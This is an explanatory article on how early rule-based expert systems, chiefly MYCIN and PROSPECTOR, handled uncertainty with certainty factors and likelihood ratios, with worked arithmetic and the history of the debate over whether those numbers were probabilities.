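# Uncertainty in early rule-based expert systems: MYCIN, PROSPECTOR and the dispute over whether their numbers were probabilities

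## What is a rule-based expert system, and why did its rules need numbers?

A rule-based expert system is a computer program that stores specialists' knowledge as if-then rules and links the rules together to reach conclusions. Researchers in California built several influential ones in the 1960s and 1970s, for jobs such as choosing an antibiotic or judging whether a site is worth drilling for ore. Much of this knowledge was uncertain, since a finding could point towards a conclusion without proving it. The builders therefore attached a number to most rules and wrote formulas to combine the numbers when several rules applied to the same conclusion. For more than a decade, researchers disagreed about whether those numbers were probabilities and, if not, what they were.

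### MYCIN and PROSPECTOR

Most of the argument concerned two programs, MYCIN and PROSPECTOR. MYCIN gave advice on treating bacterial infections. Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student at Stanford University, began work on it in 1972 with the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan and two Stanford physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline. The name comes from the "-mycin" ending common in the names of antimicrobial drugs.

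*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a 1984 book on the project, explains why the team built MYCIN. A laboratory usually needs 24 to 48 hours or more to identify the bacteria in a sample, and a very sick patient cannot wait that long. The doctor has to choose a drug from early clues, such as how the bacteria take up a stain, their shape, whether they grow without oxygen, and the patient's history. As evidence that doctors often chose badly, the chapter cites a 1972 study of a 500-bed community hospital, in which an expert panel reviewed the antimicrobial treatment of 340 patients and judged 13% of the decisions rational and 66% clearly irrational. MYCIN was meant to stand in when no infectious-disease consultant was available. It had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

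PROSPECTOR came shortly afterwards from SRI International, formerly Stanford Research Institute. *Subjective Bayesian Methods For Rule-Based Inference Systems* (Duda, Hart and Nilsson, 1976) set out a way of reasoning with uncertain rules, and *PROSPECTOR* (Hart, Duda and Einaudi, 1978) described the system, which used rules of this sort to help with mineral exploration. It was intended for geologists in the early stages of investigating a possible drilling site. SRI credits the program with predicting a previously unknown molybdenum deposit in Washington State.

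### How a rule does its work

One of MYCIN's rules is for identifying streptococcus, a genus of bacteria that can cause throat infections. In English, it is roughly: if the organism is gram-positive (it keeps the violet dye of a standard laboratory stain), is a coccus (round) and grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus. The three conditions, which form the rule's premise, are the evidence, and "the organism is a streptococcus" is the hypothesis.

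The rules together make up the knowledge base. Another part of the program, the inference engine, determines which rules to try and when. Because the two are separate, the team could change the medical rules without rewriting the inference engine.

An inference engine can start from the data and apply whatever rules fit, which is called forward chaining. MYCIN mostly used backward chaining, starting from a goal and working back to the facts that would settle it. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* traces how a session begins. The top rule calls for treatment if some organism requires it. Under another rule, organisms associated with significant disease require treatment, so the program must establish whether this organism is significant. Under a third, an organism is probably significant if it came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule gives the site the sample came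 from, so the program asks the doctor.

MYCIN can use the streptococcus rule when it needs to identify the organism. It first asks the doctor, because the laboratory may already have reported the identity. If the doctor does not know, MYCIN collects every rule that draws a conclusion about identity and checks each rule's conditions in turn, asking about the stain, shape and growth pattern as needed. It discards any rule with a failed condition.

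Nobody had to map how the rules connected. When the team added a rule, the program filed it under the quantity it drew a conclusion about, where the inference engine could find it. Researchers called this property modularity. Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, defined a highly modular program as one in which a programmer can add, delete or replace any unit "with no unanticipated change to other functional units". They pointed out that many rule-based systems keep behaving sensibly as someone removes rules one by one, whereas removing an arbitrary procedure from a conventional program will generally cripple it.

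Modularity mattered a great deal in practice because the doctors were not used to breaking down their own reasoning. The MYCIN team recalled in *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* that asking the doctors to tell everything they knew was useless, and that discussing difficult patients worked better. The doctors would justify a question or a decision, the programmers would write the justification as a rule, and Shortliffe could quickly show the doctors what followed from the rules they had stated.

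Modularity, however, covers two properties, which Heckerman and Horvitz (2013) called syntactic and semantic modularity in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, a paper from the 1980s that went online much later. A rule is syntactically modular if people can add or delete other rules without rewriting it. It is semantically modular if adding or deleting other rules leaves it as valid as before. The rule that parallel lines do not intersect has both properties, since no further fact about the lines can make it false. It is much less obvious whether "0.7 that it is a streptococcus" is semantically modular, because the right number might depend on what else the doctor has found out.

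### Why DENDRAL managed without numbers

MYCIN's builders got the idea of using rules from DENDRAL, a Stanford program that the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum started in the mid-1960s. DENDRAL worked out the structure of organic molecules from the readings of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks a sample into fragments and records them. Its rules had no numbers for uncertainty. One rule, which Davis and King reproduce, applies to any molecule with the estrogen skeleton and lists the bonds that break and the hydrogen atoms that move between the fragments.

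Molecules break apart statistically, but DENDRAL's builders mostly ignored this and treated each bond as either breaking or not. They also nested the rules so that contradictory evidence never arose. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, noted in the foreword to the MYCIN book that chemistry had another advantage, a clean space to search. It consisted of all the different structures, called isomers, that the same atoms can form. DENDRAL could generate candidate structures and use its rules to test them.

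In infectious disease, by contrast, no single reading narrowed the possibilities at the start, and the MYCIN team never found a workable way to nest yes-or-no rules. Cohen and Axline also talked differently from the chemists. In *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the team recalled that the doctors used phrases like "suggests" or "lends credence to" when they related an observation to a conclusion. A rule that only lends credence to a conclusion cannot settle it, so the program had to try every rule bearing on a hypothesis and accumulate the results, rather than stop at the first rule that succeeded.

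MYCIN needed numbers for both its rules and its stored conclusions. A rule's number gave the strength of its conclusion. Stored conclusions needed numbers because the system could hold several rival identities for the same organism at once; an entry might record, for example, that organism 1 is *E. coli*, 0.8. Earlier rule-based programs had not encoded uncertainty in their rules. The team first planned to use probabilities from 0 to 1, but later turned to its own measure, the certainty factor, which runs from −1 to 1. Of the roughly 500 rules in the mature system, only about 60 had no certainty factor, and those did arithmetic or saved text for printing. Every rule that connected evidence to a hypothesis had a number, though it was sometimes 1, for certainty.

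### The probability behind the dispute

Judging these numbers takes a small amount of probability theory. Let H be a hypothesis, such as "the organism is a streptococcus", and E a piece of evidence. The prior, P(H), is the probability of the hypothesis before anyone takes E into account. The posterior, P(H | E), is its probability afterwards. Both are degrees of belief: they express how probable the hypothesis is, given everything considered so far. Bayes' theorem connects them:

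P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The same equation holds for "not H", the claim that the hypothesis is false. Dividing the first equation by the second makes P(E) cancel, which leaves

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The middle term, in square brackets, is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The odds after the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 means that the evidence is irrelevant.

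Suppose a hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.1, and a finding occurs in 80% of patients for whom the hypothesis is true and in 20% of the others. The finding's likelihood ratio is 4, so it raises the odds from 1/9 to 4/9, a probability of 4/13, or about 0.31. A second finding, also with a likelihood ratio of 4, raises the odds to 16/9 and the probability to 16/25, or 0.64. Taking the findings in the other order gives the same answer.

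The second multiplication was valid only if the two findings were conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning about one finding does not change the probability of the other. The findings will still tend to occur together among patients at large, because both are more common in patients with the disease. Conditional independence assumes that the disease accounts for all of that tendency.

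If the assumption fails, the arithmetic can overstate or understate the probability. Suppose the second "finding" is a colleague's reading of the same slide, and the colleague always agrees with the first reader. The second reading adds no information, so the probability should stay at 0.31, and a program that multiplies the odds by 4 again counts one fact twice. An urn example from Heckerman and Horvitz shows the opposite error. One urn holds two black balls and one white, another holds one black and two white, and somebody draws from one of them without knowing which it is. If each ball is put back before the next draw, the draws are conditionally independent, and every black ball has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the first urn. If the urns were equally likely to begin with, two black balls then give odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. If the balls are not put back, two black balls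 prove that it is the first urn, because the second holds only one.

Unlike a prior or a posterior, the likelihood ratio measures how far a piece of evidence moves a degree of belief, not where the belief started or ended. Horvitz and Heckerman (2014), in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the 1980s, traced the idea to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. In 1878 Peirce proposed using the logarithm of the ratio, which he called the weight of evidence, because logarithms add where ratios multiply, like weights on a scale. Alan Turing and others later arrived at the same measure independently. Horvitz and Heckerman thought it had stayed obscure in AI research, and that this helped to explain why people there confused changes in belief with belief itself.

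### How many numbers a full model needs

Assuming conditional independence is attractive because it reduces the number of probabilities a model needs. One yes-no hypothesis and ten yes-no findings have 2 to the power 11, or 2,048, possible combinations. A complete probability model gives each combination its own probability, and because these must add up to 1, 2,047 of them determine the last. If the findings are conditionally independent, the model needs only 21 numbers, which are the prior and, for each finding, its probability when the hypothesis is true and its probability when the hypothesis is false.

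| Yes-no findings | Numbers in a full model | Numbers with conditional independence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 63 | 11 |
| 10 | 2,047 | 21 |
| 20 | 2,097,151 | 41 |

Each further finding roughly doubles the middle column and adds two to the last. Patient records could not supply all these numbers either. A hospital with complete records on a thousand patients would have no case for more than half of the 2,048 combinations. Charniak (1983), in *The Bayesian Basis of Common Sense Medical Diagnosis*, reported that most researchers in medical AI had turned away from probability because they thought the full model needed impossibly many numbers and the independence assumptions that would shrink it were absurd.

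When each rule carries a single number, the expert supplies the numbers and the program combines them. The dispute over MYCIN and PROSPECTOR was about what such numbers mean and whether the formulas that combine them respect that meaning, which limits the formulas that can be correct. Suppose two rules support the same hypothesis on conditionally independent evidence, and each has the number 0.7, meaning the posterior probability of the hypothesis given that rule's evidence alone. If the prior was 0.1, each piece of evidence must have had a likelihood ratio of 21, and together they raise the probability to 0.98. If the prior was 0.5, the ratios are only 7/3 and the joint result is about 0.84. If the prior was 0.7, neither piece of evidence changes the probability, so the result is still 0.7. No formula that takes in only the two 0.7s can give all three results. If 0.7 instead measures how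 much the evidence changes the probability, a formula may be able to combine the two numbers without the prior, but the program still needs the prior to tell a doctor how probable the infection is.

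## How did MYCIN calculate with certainty factors?

MYCIN's certainty factor (CF) measures how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis or counts against it. A CF of 1 means the evidence proves the hypothesis, and −1 means it disproves it. A CF of 0 means there is either no evidence or equal evidence for and against. Shortliffe and Buchanan, who published the scheme in 1975, defined the CF in terms of probability but wrote a separate set of formulas for combining CFs. MYCIN used only the combining formulas. Doctors stated each rule's CF directly, and the program never looked up a prior probability or calculated a posterior.

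### Belief and disbelief

The definition of a certainty factor starts from two quantities, each between 0 and 1. The measure of belief, MB, applies when the evidence E makes the hypothesis H more probable. It is the fraction of the prior doubt about H, 1 − P(H), that E removes. The measure of disbelief, MD, applies when E makes H less probable, and is the fraction of the prior belief, P(H), that E removes.

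MB = [P(H | E) − P(H)] / [1 − P(H)] if E raises the probability of H, otherwise 0

MD = [P(H) − P(H | E)] / P(H) if E lowers the probability of H, otherwise 0

CF = MB − MD

(Two conventions avoid division by zero: MB is 1 if H was already certain, and MD is 1 if H was already impossible.)

A finding that raises the probability of an infection from 0.1 to 0.31 cuts the doubt from 0.9 to 0.69. It removes 0.21 of the original 0.9, so MB and the CF are both about 0.23. A finding that lowers the probability from 0.1 to 0.05 removes half the belief, so MD is 0.5 and the CF is −0.5. A single piece of evidence cannot both raise and lower the probability, so MB and MD are both above 0 only when several rules bear on the same hypothesis.

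Defined this way, a certainty factor measures how much the evidence changes the probability of a hypothesis. A posterior of 0.7 corresponds to a CF of 0.67 if the prior was 0.1, 0.4 if the prior was 0.5, and 0 if the prior was 0.7. MYCIN's builders did not always keep to this reading. Shortliffe described the number stored with a conclusion as the system's "belief" that it was correct, which sounds much more like a posterior.

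The definitions make doubt about H the same quantity as belief in "not H", so the CF of H is always the negative of the CF of "not H". MYCIN relied on this for yes-no questions, such as whether a patient has a fever. It stored only the "yes", so a "no" with a CF of 0.9 became a "yes" with a CF of −0.9.

The definitions also imply that the positive certainty factors of an organism's possible identities should not add up to more than 1. MB is never larger than the posterior, and the posteriors of mutually exclusive hypotheses cannot add up to more than 1. The combining formulas did not enforce this limit. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* quotes an internal memo from January 1976 in which Shortliffe noted that the rules often broke it.

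### Numbers in a consultation

When the program printed a rule in English, it put the size of the CF into words. The evidence was "strongly suggestive" at 0.8 or above, "suggestive" from 0.4 up to 0.8, and "weakly suggestive" below 0.4.

Doctors could attach numbers to their answers too. Asked whether an organism grew in clumps, chains or pairs, a doctor could type clumps (6), chains (3) and pairs (−8), and MYCIN divided each number by 10. MYCIN treated an answer without a number as certain. Shortliffe chose whole numbers from −10 to 10 partly because they were easier to type and partly to discourage doctors from comparing them with probabilities.

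### What the formulas had to satisfy

Shortliffe and Buchanan set down conditions that any combining function had to meet:

- As supporting evidence accumulates, MB rises towards 1, and it reaches 1 only if some piece of evidence proves the hypothesis. MD behaves in the same way for opposing evidence.
- Proof overrides everything else. If MB reaches 1, MD becomes 0 whatever the opposing evidence, and the reverse holds for disproof. Proof and disproof together are a contradiction, and the CF is then undefined.
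- The order in which the evidence arrives makes no difference (commutativity).
- A potential finding that nobody knows to be true or false leaves the numbers as they were.

The condition about missing information mattered in practice because a doctor choosing a drug before the laboratory has reported will answer "unknown" to many questions. Commutativity mattered because MYCIN tried its rules in a more or less arbitrary order.

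Shortliffe and Buchanan could not derive exact combining functions from their own definitions, so they proposed approximate ones and justified them by showing that they met the conditions for combining evidence. The definitions themselves do not meet these conditions, because the result can depend on the order of the findings. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman 2013, written in 1986) shows this with a prior of 0.4 and two findings whose CFs are 0.7 and −0.5. Applying the definition to one finding after the other gives a final probability of 0.41 if the supporting finding comes first and 0.76 if it comes second.

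### The four combining functions

MYCIN needed four functions, which it used at different stages of applying a rule.

A rule's premise usually joins several conditions with "and", and these may have different CFs. MYCIN gives the whole premise the lowest of them, on the reasoning that a conjunction is only as certain as its least certain part. In Shortliffe's example, a rule concludes with a CF of 0.8 that an organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of gut bacteria, if it is gram-negative, rod-shaped and aerobic (able to grow in oxygen). If these conditions have CFs of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, the premise gets a CF of 0.6.

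Where a condition offers alternatives joined by "or", MYCIN takes the maximum, so "rod-shaped or aerobic" would get 0.8. (In the 1975 formulas, which track belief and disbelief separately, the minimum and maximum swap places for MD.)

MYCIN then multiplies the premise's certainty by the rule's own CF, so the Enterobacteriaceae rule contributes 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 instead of the full 0.8. If the premise has a negative CF, the multiplier is 0 and the rule contributes nothing. A rule that fails is therefore not evidence against its conclusion. If the absence of a finding counts against a hypothesis, someone has to write a separate rule for that.

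The remaining function accumulates evidence from different rules. If X is the belief so far and Y is the contribution of a new supporting rule, the new total is

X + Y × (1 − X)

Each supporting rule removes its own fraction of the remaining doubt, so two rules of 0.7 give a belief of 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.91. In general, rules of X and Y give X + Y − XY, which is the same whichever rule comes first. Opposing rules combine in the same way into a total for disbelief, and in the 1975 version the CF was the belief total minus the disbelief total.

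Shortliffe and Buchanan illustrated the calculation with three findings. The first supports a hypothesis with a strength of 0.3, so the measure of belief (MB) is 0.3. The second supports it with a strength of 0.2, which raises MB to 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.44. The third counts against it with a strength of 0.1, so the measure of disbelief (MD) is 0.1 and the certainty factor (CF) is 0.44 − 0.1 = 0.34.

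MYCIN had to keep the two totals separate for this to work. If it had stored only a running CF and subtracted opposing evidence as it came in, taking the findings in the order 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 would have given 0.3, then 0.2, then 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.36. Taking −0.1 last would have given 0.34.

### A chain of two rules

The conclusion of one rule can be a condition of the next. RULE124, for example, can use the conclusion of the streptococcus rule. If the sample came from the throat and the organism is a streptococcus, RULE124 concludes, with a certainty factor of 0.8, that the organism does not belong to group D, a subtype of streptococcus.

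Suppose the doctor is certain of the stain, the shape, the growth pattern and the throat. The streptococcus rule then concludes streptococcus with a certainty of 0.7. RULE124 has one condition at 1 and one at 0.7, so its premise gets 0.7, and it concludes "not group D" with 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If the doctor rates the chains only 6 out of 10, the first rule yields 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and the second 0.42 × 0.8, or about 0.34. Certainty never increases along a chain of rules, only when several rules support the same conclusion.

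A few rules mentioned the same quantity in the premise and the conclusion, so the order in which MYCIN ran its rules could affect the result. For example, one expert asked about a certain kind of skin lesion only when he already suspected *Pseudomonas*, a dangerous bacterium, and if the patient had the lesions he suspected it more strongly. MYCIN ran these rules only after it had tried all the others on the organism's identity, so that their premises would not depend on the order of the earlier rules. If two or more of them succeeded for the same organism, their order could still change the final CF, and Shortliffe acknowledged that his method only reduced the problem.

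### The 0.2 threshold

MYCIN treated a condition as false unless its CF was above 0.2. This threshold has no basis in the 1975 definitions. Shortliffe reported that the team chose it empirically, and *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* explains that it was meant to save work and spare the doctor needless questions.

The threshold saves work because, in backward chaining, checking a single condition can set off many other rules and questions. Since "and" takes the minimum, a rule with one condition at a CF of 0.05 can contribute no more than 0.05, whatever the CFs of its other conditions. The UT Austin course notes *EMYCIN CF vs. Probability Theory* give the example of a rule with conditions at 0.01, 0.02 and 0.001 and a fourth still unknown. Without a threshold, the program would go on to ask about the fourth.

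The drawback of the threshold is a jump in the arithmetic. A rule with a CF of 1 and a single condition contributes 0.21 if the condition has a CF of 0.21, but nothing if it has a CF of 0.20. Weak evidence survives if it all points to the same hypothesis, because MYCIN combines it before applying the threshold, so three rules that each contribute 0.1 give 0.271. It is lost if it is spread over several intermediate conclusions. Five of these at 0.2, each leading by a rule with a CF of 1 to the same final conclusion, would bring that conclusion to 0.67 without the threshold, but with it the final conclusion stays at 0. According to the UT Austin notes, weak support can be lost in this way, though they report no trouble from it in practice.

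The threshold also limits the length of a chain of rules. After four rules of 0.7, a conclusion has a certainty factor of 0.24, but a fifth lowers it to 0.17, too low for any further rule to use. Jerry Wallis, a later member of the Stanford group, used this limit in a system that reasoned about causes. If three rules of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7 lie between a fact and the goal, the goal gets only 0.196 even if the fact is certain, so the program can skip that line of questioning.

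In February 1976 the MYCIN team argued by email about the 0.2 cutoff, below which the program treated a result as unknown. Victor Yu, who was writing the rules for meningitis, had given many of them CFs of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.15, so that several had to succeed together to pass the cutoff. With CFs of 0.05, it took five rules. William Clancey, then a student on the project, did not see how a finding could be evidence if the program treated the result as unknown. He thought that a doctor who needed several findings before believing something should put them all into one rule. Yu replied that he had picked 0.2 because MYCIN already used it, and that he could easily adjust his numbers to another cutoff. Carli Scott, who summarised the discussion, wrote that Yu had adjusted the CFs of various rules until he found a scale that worked with the cutoff and the combining functions, and had then kept to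 that scale. The CFs on those rules therefore reflected the program's arithmetic as well as the strength of the medical evidence.

### Van Melle's revision

The 1975 formula let one opposing rule outweigh almost any amount of support. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes a case with eight or nine rules in favour of a hypothesis, with CFs between 0.4 and 0.8. Together they bring MB to about 0.999. One rule against it, with 0.8, then gives

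CF = 0.999 − 0.8 = 0.199

which is just under the threshold, so MYCIN would treat a hypothesis with eight or nine arguments in its favour as unknown. More support would not have helped. MB cannot exceed 1, so once MD is 0.8 the CF can never rise above 0.2, and the condition needs more than 0.2. An opposing rule of 0.8 was in effect a veto that only outright proof could lift. The team found that this occasionally led MYCIN to wrong conclusions.

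Bill van Melle changed the formula for EMYCIN, a version of the program without the medical rules that other people could fill with rules for their own subject. From about 1977 all EMYCIN systems used his version, which combines two certainty factors X and Y directly:

X + Y − XY if both are positive

X + Y + XY if both are negative

(X + Y) / (1 − the smaller of |X| and |Y|) if they have opposite signs

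The new formula differs only when the signs are opposite. In the example above, 0.999 and −0.8 now give 0.199 / 0.2 = 0.995. In Shortliffe and Buchanan's example, 0.44 and −0.1 give 0.34 / 0.9, or about 0.378, where the old formula gave 0.34. When the evidence for and against is nearly equal, the result stays small, as it should. For example, 0.55 and −0.5 give 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1.

The revision also saved storage, because the program could keep one running CF instead of separate MB and MD values and still get the same answer in any order. As long as the total stays positive, a supporting rule of strength Y multiplies the gap between the CF and 1 by 1 − Y, and an opposing rule of the same strength divides it by 1 − Y. The three findings therefore leave a gap of 0.7 × 0.8 / 0.9 = 0.622, or a CF of 0.378, whatever order they arrive in. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim,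 2026) puts the same property in logarithms. If each positive CF x becomes −ln(1 − x) and each negative one becomes ln(1 + x), combining two CFs amounts to adding their transformed values. The one exception is combining 1 with −1, where the formula divides zero by zero. Some programs return a neutral value there by convention.

Under the new formula, a total close to 1 is hard to lower. Starting from 0.999, three opposing rules of 0.8 lower it only to 0.875, and a fourth lowers it to 0.375. That is reasonable if each supporting rule added new evidence. If several of them relied on the same underlying fact, the 0.999 was too high, and the new formula makes that mistake harder to correct with later evidence.

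### Many weak rules

Even weak rules can quickly bring the total close to 1. This table gives the combined CF of several rules that have the same CF and support the same hypothesis.

| CF of each rule | 1 rule | 2 rules | 5 rules | 10 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.9997 | above 0.9999 |

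Ten rules with certainty factors of 0.1 each, which MYCIN would describe as "weakly suggestive", combine to nearly the 0.7 of the streptococcus rule. Mitch Model first pointed this out to the team when he was considering certainty factors for HASP/SIAP, a program that interpreted sonar signals. Such fast growth can be reasonable when the rules draw on independent evidence, but the formula treats every rule as independent, so adding rules that overlap also raises the total.

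*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* suggests that other subjects might need a damping factor to slow the growth of certainty, though nobody on the team devised one. The problem never became serious in MYCIN because often only one rule bore on a conclusion, so the accumulating function had little effect.

### One rule or three

The number of rules also depends on how the author phrases them. MYCIN did not accept a rule of the form "if A or B or C, then D", and the team encouraged experts to split it into three: if A then D, if B then D, if C then D. The two versions are equivalent in logic, and would be in MYCIN too if every rule had a CF of 1. Scott noticed that an author could get round the restriction by writing the whole "or" as the only condition of an "and" rule. With CFs below 1, this single rule gave a different result from the three separate ones.

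Suppose the expert gives a CF of 0.5 and the doctor is certain of A, B and C. The single rule takes the maximum CF of the three conditions, which is 1, and concludes D with a CF of 0.5. The three separate rules contribute 0.5 each, which combine to 0.875. With less certain findings, say 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.3 for C, the single rule gives 0.45 and the three rules give 0.67. If only A is true, both versions give 0.5.

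The MYCIN team noted that a rule author could force the results to match by adjusting the CFs, but each adjustment works for only one pattern of findings. For the three rules to add up to 0.5 when all three findings are present, each would need a CF of about 0.21, so a patient with only one finding would get 0.21 instead of the single rule's 0.5. The single rule comes closer if A, B and C are signs of the same underlying condition, since seeing all of them then adds little to seeing one, while the three rules come closer if the findings are separate pieces of evidence. The expert who supplied the 0.5 may well have had one of these cases in mind, but a reader cannot tell which from the number alone. The team never changed the program to accept "or" rules directly because, they wrote, a clear need never arose.

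## How did PROSPECTOR calculate with odds and likelihood ratios?

PROSPECTOR stored a prior probability for every proposition and two likelihood ratios for every rule. When a geologist confirmed or ruled out a finding, the program multiplied the odds of the hypothesis by the matching ratio. PROSPECTOR could report how probable a conclusion was because it had both a prior and a measure of change, whereas MYCIN's rules carried only a measure of change and the program had no prior to apply it to. Much of the method that Duda and colleagues published in 1976 is ordinary probability theory. The rest deals with contradictions among the numbers experts supply, which Duda and colleagues regarded as normal because such numbers usually contradict each other.

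### Two numbers for each rule

The two numbers are LS, the likelihood ratio when the evidence is present, and LN, the likelihood ratio when it is absent. S stands for sufficiency and N for necessity.

LS = P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

LN = P(not E | H) / P(not E | not H)

The program multiplies the odds of H by LS if the evidence is present and by LN if it is absent.

One PROSPECTOR rule infers that a region is hypabyssal, meaning that magma solidified there at shallow depth, if its igneous rocks have a morphology (form) suggestive of that environment. The rule has an LS of 300 and an LN of 0.0001. If the prior probability is 0.01, the odds are 1 to 99. Finding the right morphology multiplies the odds by 300, giving 300 to 99, or a probability of 0.75. Establishing that the morphology is wrong divides the prior odds by 10,000, giving a probability of about one in a million.

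The pair of numbers also fixes how common the finding is. Solving the two definitions together gives

P(E | not H) = (1 − LN) / (LS − LN)

and P(E | H) is LS times that. For this rule, the morphology appears in 99.99% of hypabyssal regions and in about 0.33% of all others. An expert who gives an LN of 0.0001 is therefore claiming that only about one hypabyssal region in 10,000 lacks the feature, which is a very strong claim for somebody who may only have meant "you would nearly always see it".

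### The inference network

As in MYCIN, the conclusion of one rule could be the evidence for another. A second rule, with an LS of 200 and an LN of 0.0002, uses the hypabyssal environment as evidence that the region has a favourable level of erosion, meaning that erosion has cut deep enough to bring ore near the surface without carrying it away. A third rule, with an LS of 800 and an LN of 1, supports the same conclusion using the presence of coeval (same-age) volcanic rocks.

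The builders pictured such rules as an inference network, with a node for each proposition and a link for each rule. Quinlan (1982), in *INFERNO*, described a network of the same design in AL/X, a program that diagnosed faults on oil-drilling rigs. Each node started with its prior, such as 0.001 for "the relief valve opened early" and 0.01 for "the relief valve switch has shorted". A consultation changed the numbers on the nodes but not those on the links. In AL/X the user could enter information only at the six nodes that no other node fed, and its effects travelled only towards the hypotheses. An engineer therefore could not assume that the switch had shorted and ask the program what else to expect.

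PROSPECTOR's users answered questions with a number from −5 to 5, where −5 meant certainly absent, 0 meant no opinion, and 5 meant certainly present. Most of the invented parts of the method were needed to handle the answers in between.

### Why the experts' numbers contradict each other

A full probability model of two yes-no propositions, E and H, needs three numbers. For a single rule linking them, PROSPECTOR's expert supplied four: P(H), P(E), LS and LN. Any three of these determine the fourth, so the expert's own value for it will match only by luck or careful arithmetic. Each further rule adds another surplus number. A hypothesis with two conditionally independent findings, for example, needs five numbers, and the expert gives seven. Quinlan concluded that such inconsistency was almost inevitable.

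The obvious remedy is to calculate P(E) from P(H), LS and LN instead of asking for it. That works for one rule, but in a network the same finding often bears on several hypotheses, and each rule may imply a different P(E). Suppose a finding supports one hypothesis, with a prior of 0.01, through an LS of 20 and an LN of 0.5. This implies that P(E) is about 0.03. If the finding also supports a second hypothesis, with a prior of 0.1, through an LS of 5 and an LN of 0.2, the second rule implies that P(E) is about 0.23, which contradicts the first.

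Experts also tend to say that the presence of a finding matters but its absence does not. The rule about coeval volcanic rocks has this form, with an LS of 800 and an LN of 1, but these two values are inconsistent under probability theory. An LN of 1 means that the finding is absent equally often whether H is true or false. It must then also be present equally often in both cases, so LS must equal 1.

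The expert may still have been nearly right. If volcanic rocks of the same age occurred in 8% of the favourable regions and 0.01% of the others, LS would be 800 and LN would be 0.92, so their absence would barely lower the odds. A finding can have a large LS and an LN near 1 only if it is rare even when the hypothesis is true. MYCIN's rules were one-sided in the same way by design, since a rule whose premise failed contributed nothing.

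The contradiction does real damage once the evidence is uncertain. Take a rule with P(H) = 0.01, P(E) = 0.1, LS = 20 and LN = 1. If E is true, the odds of H rise from 1/99 to 20/99, a probability of 20/119, or 0.168. If E is false, the probability stays at 0.01. Before anybody has looked, P(H) has to be the average of these two values, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

0.1 × 0.168 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.026

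The expert gave H a prior probability of 0.01, but a program that used the averaging formula would raise it to more than two and a half times that value without any new evidence. The error multiplies when several rules bear on the same hypothesis. With five such rules, each on a different finding that nobody has asked about yet, the probability of H would rise from 0.01 to 0.56.

Changing LN cannot make this rule's numbers consistent. With a P(H) of 0.01 and a P(E) of 0.1, LS can be at most 11, because even if E were always present when H is true, it would have to be present in about 9% of the other cases to occur in 10% of all cases. An expert who wants to keep an LS of 20 has to lower P(E) below 0.06, and one who also wants an LN as high as 0.95 has to lower it to about 0.003.

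### The interpolation rule

The averaging formula is itself sound probability theory. If P′(E) is the probability of the evidence after the geologist's answer, the new probability of the hypothesis is

P′(H) = P′(E) × P(H | E) + [1 − P′(E)] × P(H | not E)

The formula assumes that the geologist's observation affects the probability of H only through its effect on the probability of E. On a graph of P′(H) against P′(E), the formula is a straight line. Where P′(E) equals P(E), the line gives the stated prior, P(H), if and only if the expert's numbers are consistent.

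Duda, Hart and Nilsson's repair was to bend the line so that it goes through the stated prior anyway. Yadrick, Perrin and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of Uncertain Inference Models I*, a paper from the 1980s that tested the method on artificial cases, give the formula in two pieces:

P′(H) = P(H | not E) + [P(H) − P(H | not E)] × P′(E) / P(E), when P′(E) is below P(E)

P′(H) = P(H) + [P(H | E) − P(H)] × [P′(E) − P(E)] / [1 − P(E)], when P′(E) is above P(E)

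The result is a piecewise linear function made of two straight segments. It matches the expert's values when E is certainly false, when nothing is known beyond the prior, and when E is certainly true.

Suppose an answer of 2.5, on a scale running evenly from 0 to 5, raises the probability of E from its prior of 0.1 to 0.55, halfway to certainty. The probability of the hypothesis also moves halfway, from 0.01 towards 0.168, and reaches 0.089. The straight line would have given 0.097. The table compares the two methods over the whole range.

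| Probability of E after the answer | P(H) by the straight line | P(H) by PROSPECTOR's bent line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 (the prior) | 0.026 | 0.010 |
| 0.3 | 0.057 | 0.045 |
| 0.55 | 0.097 | 0.089 |
| 1 | 0.168 | 0.168 |

The bent line is flat up to the prior of E and rises only after that. This matches the expert's statement that only evidence for the finding counts. It also ensures that an unanswered question changes none of the numbers, a property that MYCIN's builders had written into their conditions for combining evidence.

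Probability theory does not justify the bend. Where the numbers are consistent, the two segments form a single straight line and the repair changes nothing. Where they are inconsistent, no joint distribution fits them all, so the bent line has no correct answer to approximate. Quinlan called the interpolation "a way of living with inconsistency". He noted that Duda, Hart and Nilsson had discussed several schemes, that choosing one seemed a matter of taste, and that nobody knew how much the choice affected the conclusions at the end of a long chain.

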